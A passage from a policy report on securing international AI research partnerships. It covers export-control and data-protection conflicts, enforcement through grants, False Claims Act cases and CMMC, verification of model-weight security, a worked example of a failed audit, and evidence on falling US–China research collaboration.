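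Chinese law may require the host to do the opposite. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 prohibits organisations from carrying out foreign governments' discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets those affected sue in Chinese courts. A European company with an office in Shanghai could therefore face an American penalty for serving a Chinese partner or a Chinese lawsuit for refusing. The outcome would depend partly on whether China treated the chip rule as discriminatory.

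The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. A university in Singapore may therefore find it easier to rent machines from an American cloud company than to import its own. But US authorities could then order that company to hand over any project data it controls, so the project would have a stronger reason to keep its encryption keys elsewhere.

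BIS also deleted the export-list entry for AI model weights, which it had never enforced. Partners should not treat the deletion as permission to send weights anywhere, because the June letter relied on other powers.

### Ways to avoid the conflicts

Splitting a key between countries can stop one government from obtaining it alone. In a simple scheme, software makes the key the starting value of a straight line and gives each holder a different point on that line. If the key is 42 and the line rises by 5 at each step, Britain could receive 47 (step one), Germany 52 (step two) and Switzerland 57 (step three). Any two holders can work out the line and recover 42 at step zero. One holder learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could start anywhere. Real systems use the same wrap-around arithmetic as secure aggregation.

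Key splitting works well for archives, which few people open. It is less practical for everyday work because two institutions would have to approve each use. A court could also still order a researcher to produce any file they had already decrypted. Governments can also combine their pieces of the key. The European Data Protection Board accepts split processing only if there is no evidence that authorities in the countries involved cooperate in a way that would let them reconstruct the data. An arrangement between Britain and the United States might fail that test because the two countries share intelligence closely.

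The most useful way to deal with data-protection law is to keep the data in place and send the computation to it. An American researcher could send a program to the German hospital, whose staff would run it and return only totals that identify nobody. The hospital should not let the researcher view the data remotely instead, because the board considers viewing personal data from outside Europe to be a transfer.

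This approach is less reliable for export control. Sending a model to the hospital can count as exporting its weights. Keeping the model in the United States and giving the hospital an account avoids that export, but Commerce restricted that arrangement in June. Remote computation can also trigger the chip rule if a covered Chinese company uses enough of it.

Governments could instead sign a treaty creating an international body with legal privileges. CERN, the European physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border, has such protections for its buildings and archives. A similar AI laboratory could hold encryption keys that the host country's police could not simply demand. Its staff could come from all member countries under rules written into the treaty.

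Those privileges would bind only the countries that granted them, and national laboratories working with the body would still have to follow their own laws. American export rules could apply to chips and model weights sent to the body. EU law treats sending personal data to an international organisation as a restricted transfer, even if its offices are in Europe. Negotiating the treaty would probably take years, and governments may hesitate to grant immunity to a body holding powerful models. A treaty is worth considering for a permanent shared laboratory but is a poor solution for a three-year grant.

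A licence agreed in advance for named partners is the most practical way to handle American nationality rules. The June 26 letter was a limited version of this, exempting organisations on an attached list and "their foreign national employees" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The AUKUS defence partnership is an international precedent. Since 2024, the United States has let approved organisations in Britain and Australia exchange much controlled defence technology without a separate licence for each transfer.

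For an AI project, the licence should name the partner organisations, cover all vetted staff regardless of nationality, and include later versions of the model. It should also require notice before withdrawal, so partners can finish tests and retrieve their data. Commerce granted the June exemption by letter and could have withdrawn it the same way. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend access guarantees negotiated between governments. A government would probably still insist on an emergency exception, but even a promise of 30 days' notice in other cases would have helped the allied users who lost access in June.

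The American, British and German partners could combine these methods. The hospital would keep its records and keys in Germany, and the company would obtain a licence naming both foreign partners before giving them access to its model. The British laboratory would encrypt files itself before uploading them. In the contract, the partners should promise that no outside organisation will hold a key, since none of them can promise that its government will never demand to see a file.

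## Enforcing the requirements across borders

A partner's promise to protect encryption keys and model weights offers little protection unless the other partners can detect violations and respond to them, and both are harder across borders. An American funder can stop paying a laboratory in another country, but it cannot search the laboratory's computers. An American court has little power over a researcher who never visits the United States.

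Governments and partners have several ways to enforce security rules, and each needs different evidence.

| Instrument | Who can use it, and against whom | Evidence needed | If the offender is abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions | A funder, against whoever signed the grant | A breach of the grant's terms | The funder can stop paying, but may struggle to get money back |
| US False Claims Act | The US government or a whistleblower, against anyone who obtains federal money with a false statement | A false statement that mattered to the payment, made knowingly or recklessly | A foreign court may refuse to enforce the judgment |
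| US export-control penalties | The US government, against exporters and some recipients | An unlicensed export; for a crime, also intent | Prison requires extradition, but the government can cut off US technology without it |
| Contract claims | Any partner, against any other | A breach, and usually a measurable loss | Courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards |
| Key withdrawal | Whoever controls the keys, against anyone who needs them | Whatever the contract specifies, which can be mere suspicion | Works at once in any country, but not on data already decrypted |

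### Funding conditions

When a university applies for a grant, one of its officials usually certifies that it meets the funder's conditions. NSF's planned ban on listed partners would rely on this kind of certification. The agency's letter lists no penalties, but Steptoe notes that federal agencies have previously disqualified proposals, ended awards and excluded organisations from future programmes.

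A foreign partner often has no direct agreement with the funder. It receives its share of the money from the lead university, which has to put the funder's terms into its own contract with the partner. The lead university must enforce those terms in a country where it may have no staff, and the funder will hold it responsible if it fails. The EU's research programme has a similar arrangement for "associated partners", which take part without EU money and do not sign the grant agreement. The funded partners must ensure that the relevant obligations also apply to associated partners.

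A dispute over virus research showed the limits of this system. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, which passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH later asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks and did not get them. In 2023 the US government barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, but even this severe penalty did not produce the notebooks.

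NIH responded by requiring foreign partners to give the lead organisation access to their notebooks and data at least once a year. An AI project could similarly require each laboratory to send its access logs to the others every month. The partners would then already hold much of the evidence if a dispute arose later.

### The Pentagon's audit of 30 universities

In August 2026 the US Department of War told 30 American universities and technical institutes to review their work with organisations on its 1286 list of problematic foreign institutions, and with organisations linked to renamed Confucius Institutes, which are Chinese-backed language and culture centres. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, dates the order to August 17. The department said the universities had until August 31 to assess whether sensitive research was exposed, end problematic partnerships and report back, or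 they could lose eligibility for future federal research money. The announcement did not name the universities (Fortune, 2026).

By October all 30 audited universities had satisfied the Pentagon. Together they had taken more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). Some had also cut ties with organisations that were not on the list, as a precaution. The Pentagon praised seven universities for going beyond the minimum, including Penn State, Virginia Tech and the University of Texas at Austin.

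The audits are good evidence that American universities will act within weeks when their funding is at risk, but much weaker evidence that anyone prevented a leak. The universities investigated themselves, and the announced total does not separate listed partners from unlisted ones or indicate what the projects involved. A university with two weeks to report also had an obvious reason to end a harmless partnership instead of defending it. The order put no duties on the foreign partners, and they had no formal way to contest the result.

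### False statements about security

Under the US False Claims Act, a person or organisation that knowingly uses a false statement to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" covers recklessness but not honest mistakes, so a university official who signs a security certificate without checking it risks liability. People with inside knowledge can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

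In October 2024, Penn State agreed to pay $1.25 million over government allegations about its security practices on 15 contracts and subcontracts involving the Pentagon or NASA between 2018 and 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*. The university had reported that some required security controls were missing. The government alleged that it misstated when it would add them, did not follow through, and used a cloud provider that did not meet the Pentagon's requirements. An organisation that discloses missing controls can therefore still face government claims over its plans to add them.

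Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab did sensitive cyber-defence research for the Pentagon, but the government said that the lab had no security plan until at least February 2020 and failed to install, update or run anti-virus tools until December 2021. In December 2020 the university gave the Pentagon a security score of 98 out of 110 for the whole campus. According to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the government alleged that no campus-wide computer system existed and that the score applied to a "fictitious" environment. Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* adds that the university's research corporation allegedly certified that its payments complied with the agreements, without disclosing the security failures.

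Georgia Tech argued that the security rules did not apply to its contracts, then settled in 2025. Neither its settlement nor Penn State's includes a finding of liability.

The payments were small compared with the contracts. Mondaq, a legal publisher, puts the two Georgia Tech contracts at about $31.2 million and the university's potential liability at more than $90 million. The settlement was less than 3 percent of the contracts' value and about 1 percent of that liability. Crowell & Moring (2024) suggest that Penn State may have paid less because the government could not point to a breach, and a breach would have made financial damage easier to prove. If so, the law is weakest before a theft, when security reviewers most need it.

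The False Claims Act's more useful feature may be its reward for insiders. Two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team brought the case against the university and received $201,250, or 23 percent of the settlement. The former chief information officer of Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory received $250,000, or 20 percent of that university's settlement. These insiders knew about weaknesses that a funder could hardly have noticed from a form.

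Whistleblowers' right to sue is still being challenged in court. A federal judge in Florida ruled that their suits violate the constitutional rules for appointing government officers. An appeals court reversed that decision on September 1, 2026, but sent two other constitutional arguments back to the judge. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court.

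The government also pursues universities that conceal foreign ties. Stanford paid $1.9 million over proposals that allegedly left out foreign support for 12 of its staff, according to the Department of Justice's *Stanford University Agrees to Pay $1.9 Million*. In February 2026, the University of Texas at San Antonio agreed to pay nearly $130,000 over a NASA project whose lead scientist had allegedly worked closely with researchers in China. The university had also allegedly listed papers as NASA-funded when they were not, according to *Texas university pays to resolve claims it defrauded grant program* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, 2026).

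Ohio State, by contrast, agreed in August 2026 to pay $2.1 million over a professor's alleged Chinese positions and funding. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* classes the whole sum as restitution. The government says the university learned in 2019 that the professor belonged to a Chinese talent programme but did not tell the funders until 2023. The university denies the allegations. The agreement still allows the government to bring a False Claims Act case over the same conduct.

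A foreign laboratory that causes an American university to make a false claim to the US government can be liable, but the government may be unable to collect. For example, Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 prohibits British courts from enforcing foreign judgments that double or treble the damages. The American university that certified compliance will therefore usually pay for its foreign partner's failure, so it should ask for evidence before repeating the partner's assurances.

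### Export-control penalties

The Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty for exporting without a required licence, even if the exporter did not know about the rule. The maximum is roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In 2021 Princeton University agreed to pay $54,000 over 37 shipments of animal pathogen samples to research institutions abroad, after reporting the shipments itself.

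A criminal conviction also requires proof that the person acted wilfully, and can bring up to 20 years in prison. The best-known university case arose under the separate law on military technology. John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, worked on an Air Force project to develop plasma devices for controlling drones. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to controlled data. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year sentence. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the official list of military items. University staff had warned him about the rules, which made his intent easier to prove.

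In a similar prosecution over AI weights, the government would first have to show that sending the weights required a licence. This would be difficult because the Bureau of Industry and Security has deleted its list entry for them. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June would provide a clear rule, but only for the company and models it named.

If the offender is abroad, the United States needs another country to arrest and extradite them, and some countries do not extradite their own citizens. But the Commerce Department can, without going to court, ban a foreign laboratory from receiving American technology. For a laboratory that depends on American chips, a ban may be worse than a fine. It is a poor remedy for careless storage of a research file, though, because it would also hurt colleagues who had done nothing wrong.

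### Contract claims

Partners can also enforce the rules themselves. A contract can give each of them the right to inspect the others, suspend sharing and claim damages without waiting for a government to act.

International contracts often send disputes to private arbitrators in a neutral country. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 countries will enforce most of the resulting awards, so a Canadian company could collect from a Dutch laboratory without retrying the case in a Dutch court. But arbitration takes months, and the remedy is usually money. For an urgent order to preserve a server or stop someone using a file, the company would probably still need a Dutch judge. The partners should agree in advance what a lost model is worth, because the owner will find it hard to prove the loss afterwards.

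### Independent certification of defence contractors

Georgia Tech and Penn State had both graded their own security. The Pentagon designed its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) partly to replace such self-assessments with outside checks.

CMMC has three levels. Level 1 covers basic protections, and contractors assess themselves every year. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, the standard for sensitive federal information; some contractors may assess themselves, while others need an authorised outside assessor. Government assessors check Level 3, which adds protections against more capable attackers.

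An assessor reads the contractor's documents, interviews its staff and tests its systems. The contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it fails to meet, depending on their importance. If it scores at least 88 and meets all the essential requirements, it can get a conditional certificate and has 180 days to meet the rest. A full certificate lasts three years, but a senior official has to confirm each year that the contractor still complies. A false confirmation can lead to a False Claims Act case.

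The outside checks have mostly not become compulsory. The first phase, which began in November 2025, relies on self-assessment. The second would have required many contractors to hire outside assessors from November 10, 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it in July (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*). In May, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported only about 100 authorised assessment organisations, when experts thought the scheme needed thousands.

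The Pentagon then asked contractors for their views and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts, according to Cummings's *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October a Pentagon task force outlined short- and medium-term changes. During the pause, the Pentagon is relying on self-assessments and its own evaluations.

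Foreign companies can get a CMMC certificate, and those that handle the protected information on American defence contracts have to meet the same requirements as American companies. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or another government's approval cannot replace a CMMC certificate. Canada has set up a similar programme based on its own version of SP 800-171, partly in the hope that the two countries will recognise each other's certificates.

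Most AI partnerships have no defence contract, so CMMC does not apply to them. A foreign laboratory could still pay a qualified assessor to check its compliance with SP 800-171 and share the result with its partners. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants CMMC to depend less on checks at a single point in time. Relying on such checks is also a problem for AI partners, since a three-year certificate could outlast several generations of models.

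### Certificates that other countries accept

Without mutual recognition, a laboratory with partners in five countries might have to pass five audits of the same computers. Governments already recognise one another's security checks in some fields, but these arrangements differ in what they cover.

The closest cooperation is between the United States and Canada, which jointly validate cryptographic modules and accept the same certificate. A shared certificate works because a module is a small, fixed product that an independent laboratory can test against a published standard.

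The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement covers a wider range of products, and about 30 countries take part. A laboratory tests a product against published security requirements, a national authority certifies it, and the other members accept the certificate. Members normally accept certificates only up to the second of seven assurance levels, unless they have jointly written the requirements for that type of product.

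Under bilateral agreements on classified information, each government vets its own people and buildings, vouches for them to the other, and promises to protect shared secrets at an equivalent level. The recipient usually has to report any loss and get permission before passing material to a third country. Frontier model weights need these checks, but they would make ordinary research very difficult. Few universities have cleared buildings, and colleagues from other countries would need separate permission. The number of bilateral agreements also grows quickly, from three for three countries to 45 for ten.

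| Arrangement | What it covers | Could it carry AI security certificates? |
|---|---|---|
| US-Canadian cryptographic validation | One version of an encryption module | Only for the encryption in an AI system |
| Common Criteria | One version of a security product | Yes, for processors, gateways and key-storage devices; no, for whole laboratories |
| Classified-information agreements | People, buildings and secrets that governments protect | Yes, for frontier weights if the governments classify them; no, for open research |
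| ISO/IEC 27001 certificates | An organisation's management of security, within a stated scope | Yes, for unreleased data and code at SL2, if the scope covers the project's systems |
| CMMC | Systems that hold US defence information | Not across borders until governments agree to recognise each other's assessments |

None of these schemes could certify an AI laboratory at SL3, the level at which partners with copies of valuable weights need the most help. The cryptographic programme is probably the best model for a new scheme. Governments would agree on one published test, let accredited assessors in any member country run it, and publish a list of certificates with their scope and expiry dates. They would also need a way to suspend a country whose assessors passed laboratories too easily.

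### Technical evidence

A certificate describes a laboratory on the day of the assessment, but partners can use technical evidence to check what happens afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check one another's compliance with AI treaties, assuming a powerful state is trying to cheat. Research partners have an easier task because they can make access to buildings and records a condition of joining.

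An attestation report covers only one machine, so it can't rule out a second copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

A chip can also provide evidence of its location. Servers in known places send it a message and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from within 200 kilometres of the server. A partner could use this to check that a machine has not left the agreed country. However, someone who extracts the chip's private key can sign replies from anywhere.

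Each entry in a tamper-evident log contains a hash of the one before. If someone at the host laboratory changes entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The host could hide the change by recalculating every later entry, so it should send the latest hash to the other partners each day. The partners could then detect any change to older records, but not an event that the host never logged.

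*Spot checks.* Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could re-run some of a data centre's declared jobs elsewhere to see whether the descriptions were true. Random checks are good at finding frequent violations but poor at finding a theft of model weights, which needs to happen only once. Suppose a laboratory has falsely described 10 of its 1,000 jobs and an inspector re-runs 50 at random. Each false job has a 95 percent chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all ten is about 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 60 percent. The inspector would need to re-run about 260 jobs to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If only one job was false, re-running 260 would catch it just 26 percent of the time.

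Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately, while most of the technical tools they describe need years of development. They also rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective, which fits the Georgia Tech and Penn State cases. Each laboratory's staff should therefore have a confidential way to report problems to someone outside their institution.

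An owner can keep the key to its weights and release it for one day at a time, after a successful attestation check. If the partner fails an inspection, the owner stops renewing the key. Withdrawing the key does not require a foreign court and is probably the fastest sanction available across a border. This control has to be part of the system from the start, because an owner cannot withdraw a key that the partner generated for itself. A dishonest partner could also attack the machine while the key is in its memory. The other partners also need some protection against the owner cutting them off over an unrelated dispute.

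### How much inspectors should see

An inspector who examines a laboratory's defences learns how to get past them, and one who re-runs its training jobs may also learn its methods. Rival companies and governments will be reluctant to allow either kind of inspection. Showing controlled source code to a foreign inspector can also be an export that requires a licence.

International inspectors of chemical plants have for decades had to check compliance without seeing everything at a site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country facing a challenge inspection can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms that the inspectors pick at random. It must also make reasonable efforts to show them in some other way that whatever it hides complies with the treaty.

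AI partners could adopt similar rules and use software for some of the inspection. Both sides would approve a test program, run it in an enclave on the laboratory's records and release only a pass or a fail. For logs, the software can arrange the hashes of the entries in a tree. An inspector can then confirm that one entry belongs to a log of a million entries by checking about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, without reading the others. To re-run whole jobs, the two sides would need a data centre that both trust, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to arrange between rival states.

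These methods only detect problems that someone thought to check for beforehand. An experienced inspector walking through a laboratory may notice things a pass-or-fail program would not look for, such as a password on a whiteboard or an unlisted server under a desk. Most partnerships would do better to use an independent security firm from a country with no stake in the project. Its inspectors should leave their notes on site and give the full findings to the laboratory. They should send the other partners a shorter report with the severity of each problem and the deadline for fixing it, since a detailed list of weaknesses would be valuable to a thief.

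### One failed audit in a three-country project

Suppose a Canadian company shares the weights of a capable model, a two-terabyte file, with a British university and a Dutch laboratory. All three have agreed to yearly audits at SL3. At the Dutch laboratory, the auditor finds an unencrypted copy that a researcher put on an ordinary file server 210 days earlier to save time. The server keeps logs for only 90 days, so they don't cover the first 120 days the copy was there.

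| When | What happens | Who can make it happen |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The auditor tells the laboratory and both partners | The auditor, if the contract requires direct reporting |
| Day 1 | The company stops releasing keys to the laboratory and closes its accounts | The company alone |
| Day 2 | The partners revoke the laboratory's certificates, remove it from encrypted groups and replace all the keys it knew | The company and the university, on their own systems |
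| Day 2 | The laboratory disconnects the server and makes an exact copy of its disks for investigators | The laboratory, or a Dutch court if it refuses |
| Day 3 | The partners notify funders and any authorities that the law or a licence requires | Each partner in its own country |
| Weeks 2 to 6 | Investigators examine the disks, the remaining logs and the researcher's other devices | The laboratory's consent under the contract; the Dutch police if they suspect a crime |
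| Month 3 | After a second audit, the laboratory gets a monitored account instead of the weights | All three partners |

If the laboratory starts by deleting the stray copy, it may destroy the only evidence of who opened it. A certificate that the company has cancelled still works on any system that does not check the list of cancelled certificates. Certificates that expire after a day limit the damage when a system skips this check.

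The laboratory may also have an official copy, encrypted with its own storage key, which the company cannot revoke from Canada. The company can demand that the laboratory delete the file and sign a statement confirming the deletion, but no test can prove that nobody kept another copy. If the company had kept control of the storage key, it could have locked the official copy on the first day, but the unencrypted copy would still have been readable.

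The investigators find no suspicious transfers in the 90 days of logs, but the other 120 days have no record. A thief could have sent out the whole file in those 120 days at about 1.5 megabits per second, roughly the traffic of one low-quality video stream, and nobody can now tell whether that happened. If the contract had required every laboratory to send its logs abroad each month, the investigators could have checked the whole period.

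The company may recover some money through arbitration, and the funder may reclaim part of its grant. Neither can get back a stolen copy of the weights or anything a thief has learned from them. The company must decide whether to assume a competitor has the model and, if so, whether to release the replacement sooner. It should also have the British university's servers checked that week, because a researcher there may have taken the same shortcut.

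## Effects on research speed, cost and collaboration

Security reviews and encryption rules make research partners wait for approval, spend money on staff and equipment, and work somewhat more slowly day to day. They also prevent some partnerships from forming. The evidence is strongest for these lost partnerships, because published papers show who worked with whom. The benefits are harder to measure, because nobody can count the thefts that a rule prevented.

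### Waiting for approval

Official deadlines and targets give a rough idea of how long export licensing takes. A 1995 executive order gives US agencies 90 days to decide an export licence application or refer it to the president, though the count can pause while the applicant answers questions. Britain aims to decide 70 percent of standard export licence applications within 20 working days and 99 percent within 60. A university's own review of the partner may add to these times.

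Some of the delay may come from understaffing rather than the checks themselves. British MPs said a better-resourced system would let universities form lucrative links with China without compromising national security, according to Times Higher Education's *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026).

Delays get longer as a project adds partners, because it usually cannot start in full until the slowest review ends. For example, if each of five partners independently has an 80 percent chance of clearing review within 60 days, the chance that all five clear in time is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33 percent. The last column below also assumes that a pending review is equally likely to finish on any given day, however long it has already taken.

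| Partners under review | Chance that all clear within 60 days | Average wait for the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 37 days |
| 2 | 64% | 56 days |
| 3 | 51% | 68 days |
| 5 | 33% | 85 days |
| 10 | 11% | 109 days |

For five partners to have an 80 percent chance of starting together after 60 days, each would need a 96 percent chance of clearing review by then. With the original odds, they would have to allow about 117 days for the same chance.

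Real reviews are not independent, because one agency's backlog can delay several partners at once. If all five reviews always cleared or failed together, the chance of all five clearing would be 80 percent, compared with 33 percent if they were independent. For most projects, the chance is probably between those two figures.

If the lead university requested five reviews one at a time, waiting for each to finish, they would take 186 days on average, more than twice as long as five at the same time. Partners can also start the open part of the work during the reviews, such as designing a test on public data, and share the sensitive files as each review ends.

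### Staff and equipment

Record-keeping takes up much of the staff time. *Research Security Regulations* (2025), guidance from COGR, an association of American research universities, lists the duties of one small part of a university, the office that licenses its inventions. That office should record every agreement with a foreign party that involves payment or anything else of value, and agree on a way to value shares and in-kind help. It also has to use consistent names for foreign organisations so the university does not miss or double-count a payment.

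The university needs those records because twice a year it must report to the Education Department any foreign gifts and contracts that total $250,000 or more from a single source. NSF requires a separate annual report on support of $50,000 or more from organisations associated with countries of concern. Both requirements apply to the institution as a whole, so someone has to add up the payments that different departments received.

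In 2022 COGR surveyed its members about the cost of new federal disclosure rules. It projected first-year costs of more than $100,000 for a smaller institution, more than $400,000 for a medium-sized or large one, and more than $50 million nationwide. The projections came from universities, which had an interest in showing that the rules were expensive. They cover only disclosure and exclude the costs of export licences, secure computers and the later bans on listed partners.

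A cost of $400,000 is 0.04 percent of annual research spending at a university that spends $1 billion, while a cost of $100,000 is 0.2 percent, five times the share, at one that spends $50 million. Universities may also be unable to pass the cost on, because the US government caps the administrative costs they can charge to federal grants, and many have already reached the cap.

Secure computing adds larger costs. When the Pentagon issued its CMMC certification rule in 2024, it estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment would cost a small organisation about $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000 over three years. Those figures exclude the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because the Pentagon assumed contractors had already met them. A university starting from nothing would first have to buy the equipment and hire people to run it.

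Assessments cost small and large organisations similar amounts, so they take a larger share of a small project's budget. A $105,000 assessment would use about a fifth of a three-year, $500,000 grant. Several projects can share the cost of one certified environment, but an AI group may need GPUs in it that other users do not want to pay for.

### Slower daily work

The evidence on how security measures affect researchers' daily work is mostly expert opinion. RAND's experts, for example, disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data were a slight inconvenience or harmed legitimate work. Engineers have measured how much protected computation slows computers, but those measurements don't include researchers' time.

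Researchers' time may matter more. In the British enclave test with Anthropic, preparation and approval took far longer than the computing, though one demonstration with public data is weak evidence about routine work.

A developer on an isolated network cannot install a software library or use a hosted coding assistant until someone brings the tool inside. The time lost depends on how often this happens. In a hypothetical case, a researcher who makes three requests a week, each holding up work for two hours, loses 15 percent of a 40-hour week. If the laboratory keeps approved copies of common libraries inside the network, so that the researcher needs only one request a month, the loss falls to about 1 percent. Partners could measure the actual loss fairly easily by timing the same tasks inside and outside the protected network before they commit to it.

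### The fall in joint US–China papers

The largest body of evidence on lost partnerships concerns the United States and China. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* (Simon and Wagner, 2025) cites US National Science Foundation figures showing that the number of papers with authors in both countries fell 18 percent, from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022. It also cites data from Clarivate, a company that indexes scientific papers, showing a fall of nearly 20 percent between 2017 and 2024.

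Over the same seven years, US-EU joint papers rose by 21 percent and US-India joint papers nearly doubled, so American scientists were not withdrawing from international collaboration in general.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* puts the peak two years later, in 2019. The analysis covers more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies that the institute considers critical. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 but only slightly more than a quarter by the time of the analysis.

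Public money for joint projects fell much faster than the number of papers. ASPI reports that UK Research and Innovation, Britain's national funding agency, spent £112 million on collaborative projects with China in 2016 and £400,000 in 2022. Australian Research Council funding for projects with partners in China fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024. Papers can take years to appear, so the full effect of these cuts may not be visible yet.

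ASPI treats the decline as a sign that policies to protect research are working. Simon and Wagner, who want more engagement with China, treat it as a loss to American science. The decline could be either, depending on how many of the missing projects would have done harm, which a count of papers doesn't show.

### Why the number fell

Security policy is only one possible cause of the decline in research collaboration with China. China also needs foreign partners less now. According to Simon and Wagner, more than 35 percent of Chinese papers had a foreign co-author in 2000 and less than 18 percent did in 2023, while total output grew rapidly. Chinese scientists have also been returning from the United States, and some groups in China choose to avoid American partners.

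The pandemic is another possible explanation for the decline, although it cannot explain a fall that began in 2017, or even a peak in 2019. An analysis by the publisher Springer Nature's team in China, reported by Scientific American, found that China's collaboration with other countries had declined since the pandemic, mainly because of the United States. China kept its borders largely closed until January 2023, which made visits and exchanges difficult.

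Several American policies also changed around the same time. Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* notes that since roughly 2018, the United States has tightened visas and federal investigators have pursued Chinese American scientists. The best-known investigations came under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Some effects appeared earlier. Economania's *Science under strain* (2025) summarises research which found that the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent after 2016 compared with that of similar colleagues.

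Joint work held up in medicine and earth science but fell sharply in fields such as wireless communications. This difference is the best reason to think that security concerns played a large part in the decline. The figures end before funders introduced their 2026 rules, so they provide little evidence about the effect of bans on listed partners.

### Joint work on AI

Studies of AI give a less dramatic picture than the headline figures. Simon and Wagner found that joint US–China papers on "advanced neural network applications" had fallen by 54 percent over a decade, but this is one narrow topic within AI. Papers on topic modelling, an older technique for sorting documents by subject, fell by 51 percent, although no one had much reason to restrict that work. Researchers may have moved on to newer methods, which could also explain part of the fall in neural network papers.

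Broader counts show that growth in joint US–China AI research slowed and then perhaps stopped. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford's finding that joint AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021. It also links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between the two countries. Joint US–China research in all fields fell by 5 percent in 2021, but AI was an exception, according to ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks emerging technology.

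More recent figures come from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, written for the magazine WIRED, Knight used an AI coding tool to go through the 2025 papers and found that 141 of the 5,290 involved both American and Chinese laboratories. In 2024, 134 of 4,497 papers did. The number rose slightly, but the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, a change small enough to be chance.

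Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They date the peak of collaboration to between 2017 and 2021 and call the years since a "strategic bifurcation", in which political decisions increasingly shape who works with whom.

The United States and China may have started drifting apart in AI research long before the recent security rules. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, analysed about 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. For each year, they compared the number of papers any two countries shared with the number expected if partners were chosen at random, given each country's total number of collaborations and partner countries. American and Chinese researchers have worked together less than expected since the 2000s, and the gap has widened even though the number of joint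 papers rose.

This finding weakens the case that research security caused the whole divergence. If the two countries were already moving apart when American universities were encouraging work with China, there must have been other causes, such as language, distance or the growth of large research communities at home. The data stop in 2021, so they cannot show whether later rules made the gap grow faster.

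Gallo and colleagues also found that Britain and Germany had moved closer to the United States in AI research and away from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel had moved closer to both the United States and China. A ban that covers anyone who works with a listed Chinese organisation would therefore put more pressure on a French or Canadian partner than on a British one.

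Losing Chinese partners probably hurts AI researchers more than it once did. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, a study of 5 million AI papers, found that joint work has more influence than either country's work alone. Part of that advantage may arise because strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, so working across the border would not necessarily improve an average team's papers.

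Restrictions can affect conferences as well as joint projects. In March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS caused an uproar by announcing that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions and trade restrictions, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The year before, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at the conference, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the top contributor.

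### What happened to scientists with Chinese partners

Studies of individual scientists come closer to showing cause and effect than counts of papers do. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) looks at what happened after the US National Institutes of Health began asking universities in 2018 to investigate undisclosed foreign funding.

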